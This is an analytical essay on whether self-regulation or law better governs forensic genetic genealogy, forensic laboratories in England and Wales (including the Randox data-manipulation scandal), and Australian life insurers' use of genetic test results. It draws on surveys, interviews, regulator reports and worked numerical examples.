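Investigators had used a closed database in the Golden State Killer case. Barbara Rae-Venter, a genealogist on the case, told the Los Angeles Times that she had uploaded the crime-scene DNA to MyHeritage without telling the company. An FBI lawyer had approved this because, by her account, he thought police were entitled to go wherever the public could. The 2019 policy contradicted that view, but the practice continued after the Golden State Killer case. The Intercept reported that the FBI and a cold-case team in Riverside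 County, California, had identified the victim of a 1996 homicide through MyHeritage, against the company's terms. MyHeritage did not respond to questions about the identification, and the FBI declined to comment.

Another case concerned William Leslie Arnold, who murdered his parents in Nebraska in 1958 and escaped from prison in 1967. A US marshal who took over the case in 2020 collected DNA from Arnold's brother. It matched a man who turned out to be Arnold's son. Arnold had died in 2010. Leah Larkin, the genealogist who writes The DNA Geek, argues that the investigation broke the Justice Department's policy, because the murders were already solved and the policy did not cover escapes. Moore told The Guardian that nothing had stopped investigators from using the large databases, since the brother was willing. Larkin's reading of the policy is persuasive, and she points out that none of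 the large companies' terms made an exception for willing relatives. But the marshal's agency had not named the database he used, so she was inferring that it was a closed one.

The same uncertainty surrounded the investigation into the murder of four Idaho students in 2022. For months, prosecutors did not disclose that FBI genealogists had led them to the suspect, Bryan Kohberger. They then refused to say which databases the FBI had searched, partly to protect the privacy of hundreds of innocent relatives. In 2023 Kohberger's lawyers suggested the real reason was that the FBI had used databases closed to police. Without the search records, neither the lawyers nor the companies could check. Prosecutors often argue that genealogy is only a tip, like one from an informant, and that defendants have no right to see how the search was done. There may well be other breaches that nobody outside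 the investigations has discovered.

Before Ancestry tightened its rules, genealogists told The Intercept that colleagues were asking Ancestry customers for access to their accounts, or giving its test kits to possible relatives of suspects. In August 2025, Koong reports, the company banned any use of its services, including its family trees and newspaper archive, in connection with police investigations or court proceedings. The ban alarmed genealogists, who had relied on those records even when they stayed out of Ancestry's DNA database. A platform can evidently hurt the whole field by changing its rules, but it still has trouble spotting a genealogist who signs in as an ordinary customer.

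### Should the field certify its own members?

*Investigative Genetic Genealogy is in Urgent Need of Standards*, an article by Gurney, Moore and colleagues adapted from a paper of December 2022, argued for self-regulation. They argued that people let police search their DNA because they trust the terms of service. If practitioners routinely broke those terms, people would withdraw their profiles and lawmakers might ban the technique. Police departments also had no good way to tell a skilled genealogist from an amateur, and someone who botched one case could offer to help another department. Gurney and colleagues wanted their new Accreditation Board to write the standards and to examine and discipline practitioners. States that wanted certification would rely on the Board instead of creating their own systems.

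The argument about competence is strong, because a detective who hires a genealogist once every few years can't easily judge the work. The argument about trust fits the evidence less well. Press and Moore both co-wrote the article, and Press had known for years about a breach that could damage public trust and had discouraged her colleagues from reporting it. A shared reputation gives practitioners a reason to follow the rules, but also much the same reason to hide a breach. Some of the founders may also have wanted a code because they knew about the problem first-hand.

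The feared collapse in trust does not seem to have happened either. In *Setting the Standard*, Ray Wickenheiser and Colleen Fitzpatrick, who sit on a committee that writes guidelines for the technique, told Luther that 91% of respondents to a 2025 survey supported using it to investigate violent crimes. They also said that more people had opted in to police searches. Both want the technique to succeed, but if they are right, the 2023 revelations did the field little harm.

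They also found that the Board did not test practitioners' continuing proficiency, audit their casework, or meet the international standard for accrediting bodies. Its "accreditation" is a certificate for individuals who pass an exam. Passing can show that a genealogist knows the rules, but the practitioners who viewed hidden profiles already knew them.

Police departments could give the certificate more force by refusing to hire anyone without it. Koong thinks there are more qualified genealogists looking for work than investigators ready to use them, so departments could probably require the certificate and still find someone to hire. But they have less reason to enforce the rules than the insurers and retailers that have done so in other industries. An insurer loses money when a plant is unsafe, while a police department may benefit from a broken rule if it helps the genealogist solve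 a murder.

### Maryland's law

Maryland made some of these rules legally binding in October 2021. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure §17–102* requires police to get a judge's authorisation for each search. An officer must swear, with a prosecutor's approval, that the case involves murder, rape, another serious sexual offence or a substantial and continuing threat to public safety or national security. A CODIS search must have failed to identify anyone. Other reasonable leads must also have failed, unless there is a continuing threat. Police may search only databases that tell customers about police use and ask for their consent.

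The law also protects relatives. To take a DNA sample from a relative, police must normally get written consent and record the conversation, and they may not secretly collect DNA from someone who has refused. Anyone who discloses the data without authorisation can face up to five years in prison. People can sue for at least $5,000 if their data is wrongly collected, disclosed or kept.

Some of these protections are weaker than they look. The judge has to authorise the search if the officer's sworn statement covers the required points. The law's criminal penalties apply to disclosing data and failing to destroy it, but no penalty is specifically for searching a closed database. The consent rule covers databases as a whole, so it does not clearly forbid searching hidden profiles inside GEDmatch, which is open to police.

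Other states have done less. Montana has required a search warrant since 2021 but sets no conditions on the type of case and does not license genealogists. Utah's 2023 law sets conditions but does not require a judge's approval in advance, according to the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) Sub-Panel Virtual Meeting* (2026).

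### A licence that nobody issues

Maryland's health department had to start licensing laboratories by October 2022 and genealogists by October 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 17-104* (2026). In March 2022 the official in charge wrote that her office had received no staff or money for the law and could not implement it. A colleague had written the previous year that he disagreed with most of the law. WMAR-2 News' *Maryland quietly shelves parts of genealogy privacy law* (2022) published both emails. Scripps News reported that the first deadline soon passed without a licensing programme. The Maryland General Assembly had also barred the state from restricting laboratories or genealogists until licensing existed, so they could keep working without a licence.

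The rule on court approval did take effect. The *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) 2025 Report* (2026), from the governor's crime-prevention office, counted 15 requests for searches in 2025. Judges granted all of them, and police identified four suspects. In eight of the 15 cases, police had not pursued other leads first, which the law permits only if there is a continuing threat. The same condition applied to one request because it concerned drug distribution. The report does not explain how these cases met the condition. They may all have been lawful, but since judges approved every request, it is unclear how much their review screens out. The office also complained that police were submitting little data, so there may have been more searches. Even so, the public can learn from the report that police skipped a step in eight cases, while no one could learn that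 much about the searches in Idaho.

Prosecutors and public defenders disagree about whether the law is too strict. A 2026 bill would let police search with DNA samples that do not qualify for CODIS, after a 15-year wait. The Maryland State's Attorneys' Association (2026) supported it on behalf of victims in cold cases. The Maryland Office of the Public Defender's *Position on Proposed Legislation* (2026) warned that it would nearly eliminate the standards for DNA quality and put innocent people's privacy at risk.

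In June 2026 a Maryland panel was still considering how to license genealogists. The *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis (FGGS) Virtual Sub-Panel Meeting* (2026) slides list four options. The state could certify genealogists as it does drug chemists, regulate them through licensed forensic laboratories, create a new licensing board, or accept the Accreditation Board's exam. Only the exam would need neither a new law nor state money. Candidates pay the $450 fee, and more than 30 had passed by then.

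Accepting the exam would be a form of co-regulation, close to what Gurney and colleagues proposed. It would give the Board a sanction it lacks, since a genealogist who lost the certificate could also lose the right to work on Maryland cases. But the Board would still need a way to detect breaches. Maryland could help by requiring police to record which databases they searched and letting an outside auditor compare those records with the companies' logs.

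## What do insiders say about self-regulation, and how far can interviews and documents be trusted?

Outsiders rarely see forensic genealogists at work, so several research teams have asked people in the field how its rules operate in practice. In a 2024 study, Christi Guerrini of Baylor College of Medicine and her colleagues interviewed 24 people involved in forensic genetic genealogy in the United States. According to ISHI News' summary, *Investigative Genetic Genealogy (IGG) in Practice*, the interviewees described a fast-growing private industry that largely regulated itself and provided services of uneven quality. One called it "the Wild, Wild West". ISHI News, the news site of a forensic DNA conference, wrote the summary with the help of AI and had an editor check it.

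The interviewees disagreed about whether police should search databases whose rules forbid it. Some strongly opposed these searches, partly because bad publicity could reduce public trust in the field. "We live and die by public opinion," one officer said. Others defended the searches as part of the police's duty to solve crimes. Someone who read only a code of ethics would not learn that some people in the field held this view.

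The interviews also showed that many genealogists refused to help identify dead newborns because they feared a backlash. People in online forums had "scolded" or "attacked" some who took such cases, since identification can lead to the prosecution of desperate mothers. Social pressure can evidently restrain genealogists, but only when critics know what the genealogists are doing, and few people knew that they were viewing hidden profiles on GEDmatch.

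### What 31 experts wanted

*Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* (Guerrini, Kalokairinou and colleagues, 2025) reported on a larger group. The researchers used a policy Delphi, in which experts consider a problem over several rounds so that researchers can map where they disagree. They invited 44 people, and 34 accepted. In April 2023, 27 of them met online to discuss which practices needed attention, and 31 completed a survey that August and September. The researchers offered $250 for the meeting and $100 for the survey. Among the 34 recruits, 13 listed genetic genealogy as an area of expertise, 10 law enforcement and only three running a database.

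| Proposal or practice | Favour | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use of databases against their terms of service | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| Mandatory licensing of genealogists | 22 | 3 | 6 |
| Guidelines written by practitioners and other interested groups | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| Federal law | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| State laws | 19 | 5 | 7 |
| Searches only with a court's permission and oversight | 10 | 2 | 19 |

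Breaking the terms of service was also the panel's most urgent concern. Fifteen panelists put it among their highest priorities, more than twice as many as chose any other practice. The survey ran just as the public was learning about the GEDmatch loophole, which may have strengthened opinions, although the panel had already raised the issue in April.

The 27 votes are good evidence that these experts disapproved of the practice, but they don't show how often it happens. One panellist wanted "more information on how and when this happens" before rating its importance. The researchers chose the panel for its range of experience, so 27 votes out of 31 does not mean that 87% of the profession agrees.

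### Wanting guidelines and a law

The panellists answered a separate question about each form of regulation, so they could support several at once. Since 21 of the 31 favoured guidelines and 19 favoured a federal law, at least

21 + 19 − 31 = 9

must have favoured both. By the same reasoning, at least 12 favoured both guidelines and mandatory licensing.

These views are consistent because guidelines and laws can serve different purposes. Genealogists know better than legislators how to interpret a distant DNA match, and they can update their advice when the tests improve. But a genealogist can ignore a guideline, whereas a state can use the law to stop her from working. Maryland would combine the two if it accepted the Accreditation Board's exam for its licence.

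Some panellists may also have wanted a law because it would make their own work easier. The panel gave top priority to the patchwork of laws and guidelines governing the field, and Guerrini and colleagues note that conflicting rules leave practitioners confused and distressed about their obligations. The panel also considered weak penalties and reliance on self-regulation, but neither met the researchers' criteria for a top priority. People who work under a set of rules may notice confusing ones more readily than weak ones.

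At least seven panellists favoured a federal law but opposed supervision that required a court's permission for searches. Such a requirement would slow investigations, and it could also reduce privacy. In the only known case of police using a warrant to search a genealogy database, they asked GEDmatch for relatives whose profiles the site had opted out of police searches. Guerrini and colleagues warn that warrants could also give police access to the larger databases that currently exclude them.

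The panellists disagreed about licensing too. One thought genealogists should welcome scrutiny of their work. Another thought a licence was unnecessary because a genealogist's lead is not itself grounds for an arrest warrant. A third wanted only the police to do the work, and suggested, "Train cops to do genealogy or train genealogists to be cops."

### What the public wants

The general public also favours regulation. Tjader, Smith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,123 American adults for *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs*. Of these, 78% wanted the technique regulated, 4% opposed regulation and 18% were unsure. Respondents who did not oppose regulation could choose more than one regulator. Most (54%) chose the federal government, the most popular option, followed by state governments (40%), and only 14% chose police leaders. Just a third of all respondents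 had heard of the technique before the survey, so many were giving a first impression.

The survey also tested how much people would give up for privacy. Each person made nine choices between two imaginary police programmes, and could reject both. The programmes differed in features such as how many extra cases they solved and how police obtained DNA from a suspect's relatives. The researchers could then estimate how much each feature influenced the choices.

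When asked directly, 79% of respondents said that policies should protect the privacy of database customers. But customers' privacy accounted for only 1% of the total influence on their choices, compared with 33% for the privacy of relatives who had not joined a database and 31% for the number of extra cases solved.

This doesn't show that people would accept a broken promise, because none of the programmes involved breaking a company's terms, and all of them gave police at least the names of customers. But people can sincerely agree with a principle and still give it little weight when it competes with something else they want. The same could be true of the 78% who wanted regulation and the panellists who favoured licensing, because neither group had to say what they would give up for it.

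### Inside genomics companies

For *Diversity, profit, control*, Alexis Walker (2022) interviewed people who worked in the American private genomics industry. Their main concerns were the lack of diversity in genetic datasets, control over data, and prices and profits. But those who worried about diversity in the data rarely worried about diversity among the industry's own staff. Interviewees may find it easier to criticise a problem shared by the whole field than one in their own workplace.

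Walker also worked with Elizabeth Adetiba on group interviews with industry leaders. Their paper's title includes the advice to "Forget the Age of HIPAA and Lean Into The Age of Consumer Privacy". The advice makes some commercial sense for companies that HIPAA, the health-privacy law, does not cover, but customers can only punish failures they hear about.

Drawing on interviews, surveys and focus groups, Walker (2025) reports in *The Ethical Startup?* that many companies are looking for guidance on how to make ethics part of their work. If so, an industry code could help them even without penalties, much as Responsible Care may have helped chemical firms prevent accidents. But companies that agree to discuss ethics with a researcher are probably more interested in it than those that refuse, so the finding is better evidence that some companies want help than that most do.

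### What interviews miss

Interviews can reveal why people break a rule and what their colleagues will tolerate. They are much less useful for estimating how many people break it. Suppose one practitioner in ten has searched a forbidden database, and one in five of those would admit it to a researcher. The chance that any one interviewee reports a breach is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If a researcher picks 24 people at random, the chance that at least one of them reports a breach is

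1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38

About six studies in ten would therefore find no breaches, even though a tenth of the profession had broken the rule. A lack of admissions is weak evidence that a practice doesn't exist, though a single detailed admission can show that it does.

Interview samples are often small or less independent than they look. *Genealogists' perspectives on the use of investigative genetic genealogy* (2022) draws on interviews with eight people, only two of whom had used the technique. *Lessons on Ethical Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry* (Mackie, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) draws on more than 100 interviews with managers and executives, but at only 13 companies. Ten managers at one company may all repeat what its lawyers told them, so interviewing more of them may add little.

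People also protect their reputations. Guerrini's panellists knew who the other members were, and a genealogist might hesitate to criticise the police in front of officers who could hire her. The panellists could answer separately in the survey, but the researchers still knew who they were. Interviewees may also unintentionally mislead researchers. Walker discusses "willful blindness", in which people who badly want to reach a goal push moral questions aside. A genealogist close to solving a murder, for example, may never ask herself whether she is breaking the rules.

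Researchers have loyalties and contacts too. Guerrini sits on the advisory board of the Investigative Genetic Genealogy Accreditation Board. Tjader and colleagues disclose that she is also an invited guest of a forensic scientists' working group on the technique. In 2023 she and a colleague co-wrote an article on state privacy laws with several practitioners, including Margaret Press and CeCe Moore. Press and Moore are among the genealogists whose private messages about the GEDmatch loophole The Intercept reported on.

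Such contacts probably help researchers persuade busy insiders to talk, but they could also influence whom the researchers invite and which questions seem important. A consultant with expertise in the technique suggested some candidates for the panel, although the project team made the final choice. The US National Institutes of Health funded the project, and Guerrini and colleagues published the count for every proposal, which are both reasons to trust the results. Repeating the work with a team that has no ties to the field would still be useful.

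### What a good privacy policy can hide

A researcher can avoid these problems by studying documents instead. She makes a checklist of promises, such as deleting data on request, and marks which ones appear in each company's policy. A second researcher can score the same policies and compare the results. The method also covers companies that refuse interviews, but it measures only what companies promise. Hazel used it to compare consumer genetics companies' privacy documents with their industry code.

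Suppose a DNA-testing company called Fernhill scores 19 out of 20 on such a checklist. Under its policy, customers can have their data deleted and their saliva samples destroyed within 30 days. Last year 1,000 customers asked for this, and Fernhill removed all of their accounts from its website. But its staff forwarded only 300 of the requests to the outside laboratory that stores the samples, so the laboratory still has the other 700 samples.

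Fernhill is an invented company, but its case resembles the FTC's complaint about 1Health's saliva samples. Fernhill's privacy manager sees only the website's figures, so she honestly tells an interviewer that the company honours every request. A rival's two-paragraph policy scores 6 out of 20 on the checklist, but the rival destroys every sample when asked. Fernhill would look like the better company in both the checklist and the interview. If an inspector picked ten of Fernhill's 1,000 requests at random and asked the laboratory for the samples, about seven would still be there.

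A longer policy also has more room for promises that match a checklist, so a company can improve its score by hiring a better lawyer to write it. Phillips and Charbonneau, writing on a University of Oxford law blog, accuse the industry of hiding behind extensive policies that consumers seldom read.

Even a company that means to keep its promise may fail to do so. LunaDNA offered customers shares in the company in return for their genetic data, so that they would benefit from any money it made from the data. A whole genome earned 300 shares, which the company valued at $21. According to Walker, LunaDNA never built a steady income and closed in early 2024 without paying customers anything. Someone reading its offer could have learned what customers were due, but not whether the company would ever earn enough to pay them.

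### Evidence of what firms do

Researchers can examine a firm's conduct more directly by watching people at work. Walker's wider project includes observation as well as interviews and surveys, according to Columbia University's *Organizational and Cultural Dynamics in Genomics Companies*. But people may behave better when a researcher is present, and a company can choose where she observes.

Leaked messages are useful because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them. Press's messages revealed more about the GEDmatch loophole than her profession's public call for standards did. But leakers choose which messages to release, so a few damaging exchanges cannot show how common a practice is. In court, lawyers can question witnesses under oath and demand documents, but only in disputes that get that far. Even then, information can be withheld, as when prosecutors in the Idaho murder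 case refused to say which databases the FBI had searched.

Whistleblowers can report what happens when no visitor is present, as the engineers at Peach Bottom did. But they may see only one part of a company or have a grudge against it, so their claims need checking against records. An incident report describes a specific failure, which investigators can trace to its cause. However, counting reports can make a careful company look worse than a careless one, a problem that also complicates the chemical industry's emissions figures.

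Random inspections are the best way to estimate how often a firm breaks a rule, provided the firm doesn't know in advance which cases the inspector will pick. An inspector with access to a database's logs could count the police searches that broke the database's terms. She would still need to interview the people who made those searches to find out whether they had misunderstood the terms or thought that solving a murder justified breaking them.

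## Did forensic laboratories meet quality standards before the law required it?

Some did, but many missed the deadlines. Courts in England and Wales rely on laboratories and police units to test blood for drugs, compare fingerprints and recover data from phones. From the late 2000s a public official, the Forensic Science Regulator, set standards for this work but had no legal power to enforce them. Parliament later gave legal force to much the same standards, so comparing the periods before and after can help show whether a law changes what laboratories do.

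There is fairly good evidence that a law gets more laboratories to adopt a standard, although the effect can be slow. But accreditation to that standard has a poor record of catching misconduct.

### Standards in a struggling market

The government closed the state-run Forensic Science Service in 2012, according to Peters (2017). Police then bought tests from private companies or did the work themselves. In 2011, a parliamentary committee had worried that the police were becoming the companies' competitors rather than their customers, according to a later UK Parliament report.

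Police forces also pushed prices down. Key Forensic Services, a private provider, went into administration in early 2018. Gillian Tully, the Regulator at the time, reported in *Annual Report* (2020) that later checks found the vast majority of police contracts with commercial providers were unprofitable.

The Regulator first published codes of practice in 2011. Organisations were to show that they met the standards by gaining accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body. The police, as the main customers, could enforce this by refusing to buy from unaccredited companies, but they did so inconsistently. Their contracts also did not bind their own in-house units.

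### The digital deadline

In December 2011 the Regulator announced that all digital forensics, such as copying hard drives and examining phones, would need accreditation by 2015. The deadline for most of this work later moved to 2017, according to UKAS's *Further supplementary written evidence*. There were about 46 police and other law-enforcement bodies to accredit. Tully (2018), in *Annual Report*, gave these figures for November 2017, a month after the new deadline:

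| Digital work | Law-enforcement bodies accredited |
|---|---|
| Copying hard drives and similar devices | 12 |
| Extracting and analysing data from phones | 6 |
| Extracting and analysing data from drives | 3 |
| Processing and enhancing CCTV | 2 |

Only four of the 20 to 30 private companies known to offer digital services had accreditation. But the deadline had some effect, since the number of police forces with any digital accreditation had risen from one to 16 in 18 months.

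Companies had a reason to delay accreditation because police forces gave contracts to cheap, unaccredited firms. A company that paid for accreditation had higher costs than its competitors and often got nothing in return. Many of the smallest firms had no plans to comply until the Regulator gained legal powers. Police commissioners, the elected officials who oversee police forces, pointed to budget cuts (APCC, 2018). Tully also blamed police leaders. Some senior officers had signed an acknowledgement of a problem in one type of forensic work, then later signed another for the same problem in a different type.

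Assessment against the Regulator's codes cost about £7,000 for a well-prepared organisation and £17,000 for a badly prepared one. For a police force, the greater burden was probably the staff time needed to test and document every method.

In the year from October 2016, UKAS made 23 visits to check organisations against the codes and recorded more than 700 failures, or about 30 per visit. Staff shared computer logins, left rooms unlocked and did not back up data. These organisations had volunteered for assessment and had had the codes for five years, so those that did not volunteer may well have been worse.

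### A law with a date

Fingerprint bureaux had until October 2018 to become accredited. A year earlier, every bureau had told the senior officer in charge of the work that it was on track. Only three in England and Wales met the deadline, according to Tully's *Annual Report* (2019).

By then, a European Union rule required accreditation for fingerprint work, and the regulations putting it into British law were due to take effect on 25 March 2019. Police now expected about 80% of bureaux to be accredited by that month. Tully thought it would be hard to make a clearer case for giving the Regulator legal powers.

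The 80% was a forecast, and bureaux had been preparing for years, so some would have qualified soon anyway. But Tully reported that progress was well ahead of police projections made before the regulations went to Parliament, so the law probably did speed things up. It also led forces to move staff and money to fingerprints, which markedly slowed progress on digital accreditation. A legal deadline for one kind of work can delay improvements in another if the budget stays the same.

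### What happened at Randox

Randox Testing Services analysed blood samples for the police at a laboratory in Manchester. A toxicology laboratory tests samples in batches, along with control samples with a known drug content. If the controls give the wrong result, the laboratory must repeat the batch. In January 2017 Randox told the Regulator that someone had manipulated its control data, apparently to make failed batches look as if they had passed. Police and courts had therefore received results from tests that the laboratory should have repeated. Randox suspended two employees and later dismissed them.

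The number of affected cases grew as investigators looked further. In May 2017 the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) reported more than 6,000 affected samples (*Coordinated police operation underway to retest manipulated forensic tests*, 2017). About three-quarters of the cases were traffic offences such as drug-driving, and the rest included violent crimes, sexual offences and unexplained deaths (NPCC, 2017). By December 2018 the NPCC had identified more than 10,500 cases across 42 police areas (*National operation to retest manipulated forensic samples continues*, 2018). Tully advised that drug results from the affected methods were unreliable from November 2013 onwards.

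More than 40 people had their drug-driving convictions overturned, and authorities dropped more than 50 investigations (Chemistry World, 2018). These figures don't measure how many of the original results were wrong, because some drugs break down in storage. A sample that was over the legal limit when Randox tested it could be under the limit years later.

Randox describes itself as the whistleblower, saying that it investigated an anomaly in one report, found the manipulation and immediately told the authorities. But Nick Freeman, a defence lawyer, said in Your Expert Witness' *Drug driving convictions challenged after lab arrests* that his own expert had found problems in Randox's report on a client, whose case prosecutors dropped that February. Both accounts could be true if the expert's questions led the company to check its data. The NPCC also traced the discovery to a concern about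 a single drug-driving case.

### Why accreditation missed it

Randox's laboratory was accredited throughout the scandal. The company said that the accreditation agency and other forensic providers had not found the manipulation in numerous audits, and neither had defence experts in numerous earlier cases. Assessors use a laboratory's control data to judge whether its tests are reliable, so falsifying those data can mislead them.

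UKAS responded by putting more emphasis on "vertical audits", in which an assessor follows one case from beginning to end. Tully thought these were more likely to reveal manipulation than watching staff carry out a range of tasks. Assessors had also found that little of the software forensic organisations used could trace every change to the raw data, which would make tampering easier to hide.

Tully asked the other main toxicology laboratories to audit a random selection of their cases. They found no manipulation, though she acknowledged that such small samples would probably miss it if it were rare. She also argued, correctly, that no reasonable standards could guarantee to stop skilled and determined people from cheating. Still, better records or an earlier tip-off might have exposed the problem in less than three years. In 2019 the Regulator opened an anonymous reporting line for people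 who feel unable to raise concerns at work.

The police inquiry also covered Trimega, a defunct laboratory where the suspects had previously worked. Authorities treated all of its tests from 2010 to 2014 as potentially unreliable, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Toxicology tests in court proceedings*. In 2024 Greater Manchester Police said it would take no further action against seven suspects. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator’s notification 07 2024* (2024) states that the Regulator had no legal power to investigate when the inquiry began.

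Accreditation is much better at finding weak methods than at finding fraud. While preparing for accreditation, police tested the self-service kiosks that officers use to download data from phones. The kiosks reliably copied texts, emails and contacts but were unpredictable with data from third-party apps. Without that test, an officer might have wrongly concluded that a suspect had sent no messages.

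### What changed under the 2021 Act

Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in April 2021. The Regulator gained the power to demand information in July 2022. The statutory code and the power to issue compliance notices took effect in October 2023. These notices can order an organisation to fix a problem or stop an activity. The code kept the regulatory model of the voluntary codes from 2011, according to the Forensic Science Regulator (2024).

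Experts must now state in their evidence whether they complied with the code. An organisation that falls short can usually keep working, but it has to disclose the shortfall and explain how it has limited the risk. Defence lawyers can then question the evidence, which gives police forces and companies a reason to comply even if the Regulator never punishes anyone.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report* (2026) estimates what share of cases complied with the code. The 2023 figures come from a survey before the code took effect:

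| Type of work | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human DNA analysis | Over 90% | 99.99% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 75–89% | Over 90% |
| Recovering ordinary CCTV footage | 22% | 59% |
| Extracting and analysing data from digital devices | 19% | 33% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 19% |
| Crime-scene examination | 43% | 40% |

The digital figures probably exaggerate the improvement. In 2023 an organisation that failed on one key task counted as failing on the whole type of work, whereas the 2025 figures were based on all the tasks. Organisations also reported their own compliance, and only 80 of the 136 on the survey system replied. A smaller survey put compliance for digital devices at 37% in 2024, so compliance may even have fallen since.

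Still, the Regulator reports that many organisations did not step up their work on digital standards until these became a legal requirement. Accreditation can take several years, so the full effect of the requirement may not be visible yet. The fingerprint law may have worked faster because bureaux were closer to being ready. Forces also had less room to delay, since Tully expected those without accreditation to send their fingerprint work elsewhere.

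The Regulator has enforced the code mainly by persuasion. In the year to July 2025, the office received 183 reports of possible quality problems, 77% of them from the organisations responsible, and 149 of the reports were still open. It issued five formal demands for information and no compliance notices. With nine staff besides the Regulator and a budget of about £945,000, the office could not police every laboratory even if it wanted to punish more.

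In October 2023 the Regulator learned that some organisations had done badly in tests of their ability to estimate a vehicle's speed from video. The resulting investigation, its largest, grew to cover 48 police and commercial organisations. None of those doing the work had the required accreditation. Some stopped, while others improved their methods. The Regulator warned the courts about the risks, which it could have done without its new powers, but it had to use those powers to make some organisations provide information.

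Deadlines still slip under the statutory system. Crime-scene units originally had until October 2020 to get accredited. A revised code set a new date of April 2027, which the Regulator suspended in June 2026 because many organisations needed more time. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator’s Notification* (2026) instead requires units to have a system for ensuring staff competence by April 2027, and better contamination controls and note-taking by October 2027. Dealing with the biggest risks first is sensible, but police forces may learn that the Regulator will move a deadline if enough of them miss it.

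### The burden on small providers

Compulsory standards could drive out the experts who check forensic evidence for the defence, most of whom are sole traders or very small firms. In 2019 legal aid, the public fund for defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, paid a drugs expert £72 an hour. At that rate, an expert would have to work 97 hours to pay for a £7,000 assessment, before spending anything on better procedures. Defence solicitors also generally had to choose the cheapest quote, so an expert who raised prices to cover the cost could lose the work.

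Tully accepted that accreditation costs small firms proportionately more. But she argued that a sole trader's mistake can do as much damage as a large laboratory's, and that people who work alone may fall behind without colleagues to challenge them. Her advisory council unanimously agreed that the same standards should apply to everyone.

This is a good argument for competent defence experts, but a rule that leaves defendants with no expert would make justice worse. If Freeman's account is right, a defence expert noticed problems at Randox that years of audits had missed. The Regulator has so far left this kind of review outside the code's requirements because regulation could make it unviable. Higher legal-aid fees would help. Tully supported a scheme for small firms to share a management system and review each other's work, which would also help.

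Larger organisations have complained about bureaucracy too, sometimes with good reason. Under the first version of the code, assessors inspected all 149 sites that send out crime-scene investigators, even where sites in the same force followed identical procedures. The second version requires accreditation for each department rather than each site.

### Accreditation and licensing in the United States

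Most public crime laboratories in the United States became accredited without a national law that covered all of their work. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 88% were accredited in 2014, up from 70% in 2002. But accreditation was not always voluntary, because some states require it and a laboratory needs it to add profiles to the national DNA database. Like game publishers that need ratings to get their games onto consoles, laboratories had to comply to get access to something they could hardly do without.

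Accreditation did not prevent misconduct at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation's laboratory. In 2024 the bureau reported that one of its DNA analysts had manipulated data in hundreds of cases.

Texas requires accreditation for most forensic analysis used in criminal cases, and since 2019 it has also licensed individual analysts. The Randox suspects had come from another laboratory whose results later fell under suspicion. A licensing body, unlike a laboratory accreditor, could stop a dishonest analyst from moving to a new employer, but only after someone had discovered the dishonesty.

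## Why did Australia replace its insurers' promise on genetic tests with a law?

Australian life insurers, like forensic laboratories in England and Wales, spent years under voluntary rules before Parliament legislated. In July 2019 they promised not to ask for or use the results of predictive genetic tests for policies below certain limits. In 2026 a law replaced the promise with a much wider ban. Every life insurer had signed up to the promise, and there is little public evidence that they often broke it. The promise failed mainly because it covered too little, and because many of the people it was meant to reassure had not heard of it or did not trust it.

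### Why insurers want the results

A life insurer charges more to people who are more likely to die or fall ill during the policy. A genetic test can reveal this risk years before any symptoms. If a customer knows about the risk and the insurer doesn't, she can buy a lot of cover at a price meant for someone healthier. Actuaries call this anti-selection, and the Actuaries Institute's *The use of genetic testing results in life insurance* warns that it could affect prices and the sustainability of the business.

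Suppose 1,000 people each want A$500,000 of life cover for a year. Of these, 990 have a 0.1% chance of dying, and ten carry a gene variant that raises theirs to 1%. An insurer that knew this, and had no costs or profits, would charge the 990 people A$500 each and the ten carriers A$5,000 each. If it charged everyone the same, the price would be

(990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01) × 500,000 / 1,000 = A$545

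The 990 would each pay A$45 more so that the ten could each pay A$4,455 less. But if the ten know their results and each buy A$2 million of cover, the price of A$500,000 of cover rises to about A$675. Most of the increase comes from the extra cover they buy, which is the best argument for letting insurers ask about test results when people apply for large policies.

Someone who fears the A$5,000 price may decide not to take the test. *Key issues*, an Australian Senate committee's summary of evidence on the 2026 law, cites a study of families at risk of bowel cancer. The share who declined testing more than doubled when researchers told them how a result could affect their insurance. People who avoid the test may miss screening or surgery that would have kept them alive, and their insurers may have to pay claims that early treatment would have prevented.

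### A promise with limits

Australian discrimination law allowed life insurers to use genetic results if they had actuarial data or other good grounds. In 2018 a parliamentary committee recommended a ban. The Financial Services Council (FSC), then the insurers' trade association, responded with its own partial ban. The FSC's *Moratorium on Genetic Tests in Life Insurance* (2019) bound its life-insurance members from 1 July 2019. All life insurance companies belonged to the FSC, according to the Royal Children's Hospital's *How can genetic or genomic testing impact your insurance policies*, so no competitor could gain by staying out.

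The moratorium applied to policies worth up to A$500,000 for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness and A$4,000 a month for lost income. Within these limits, an insurer could not ask for a predictive genetic test result or use one against the customer. It could still consider a disease a doctor had already diagnosed, and customers could volunteer a favourable result.

The Financial Services Council said that a moratorium, "unlike legislation", could easily adapt to new discoveries. It also planned to put the moratorium into the industry's Life Insurance Code of Practice, where a compliance committee could punish members that broke it, but this took until 2023. For the first four years, the industry policed itself without that committee, and no court or regulator could enforce the moratorium. The moratorium was due to expire in 2024, until the move into the code made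 it indefinite.

### What the government's researchers found

The federal government funded a research project, A-GLIMMER, to study the moratorium from 2020 to 2023. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* (Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues, 2023) reports the project's survey of patients. The researchers recruited 367 people who had taken a genetic test or could have had one, mainly through patient groups, professional newsletters and social media.

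Of the 151 respondents who may have tried to get life insurance, 53 (35%) reported difficulties because of their results. This figure doesn't measure how often insurers broke the moratorium. Only 12 people said the difficulty came after July 2019, and people with a bad experience were probably more likely to answer the survey. Some difficulties began with a financial adviser who told the customer not to expect cover. The moratorium also allowed an insurer to refuse a A$600,000 policy because of a test result.

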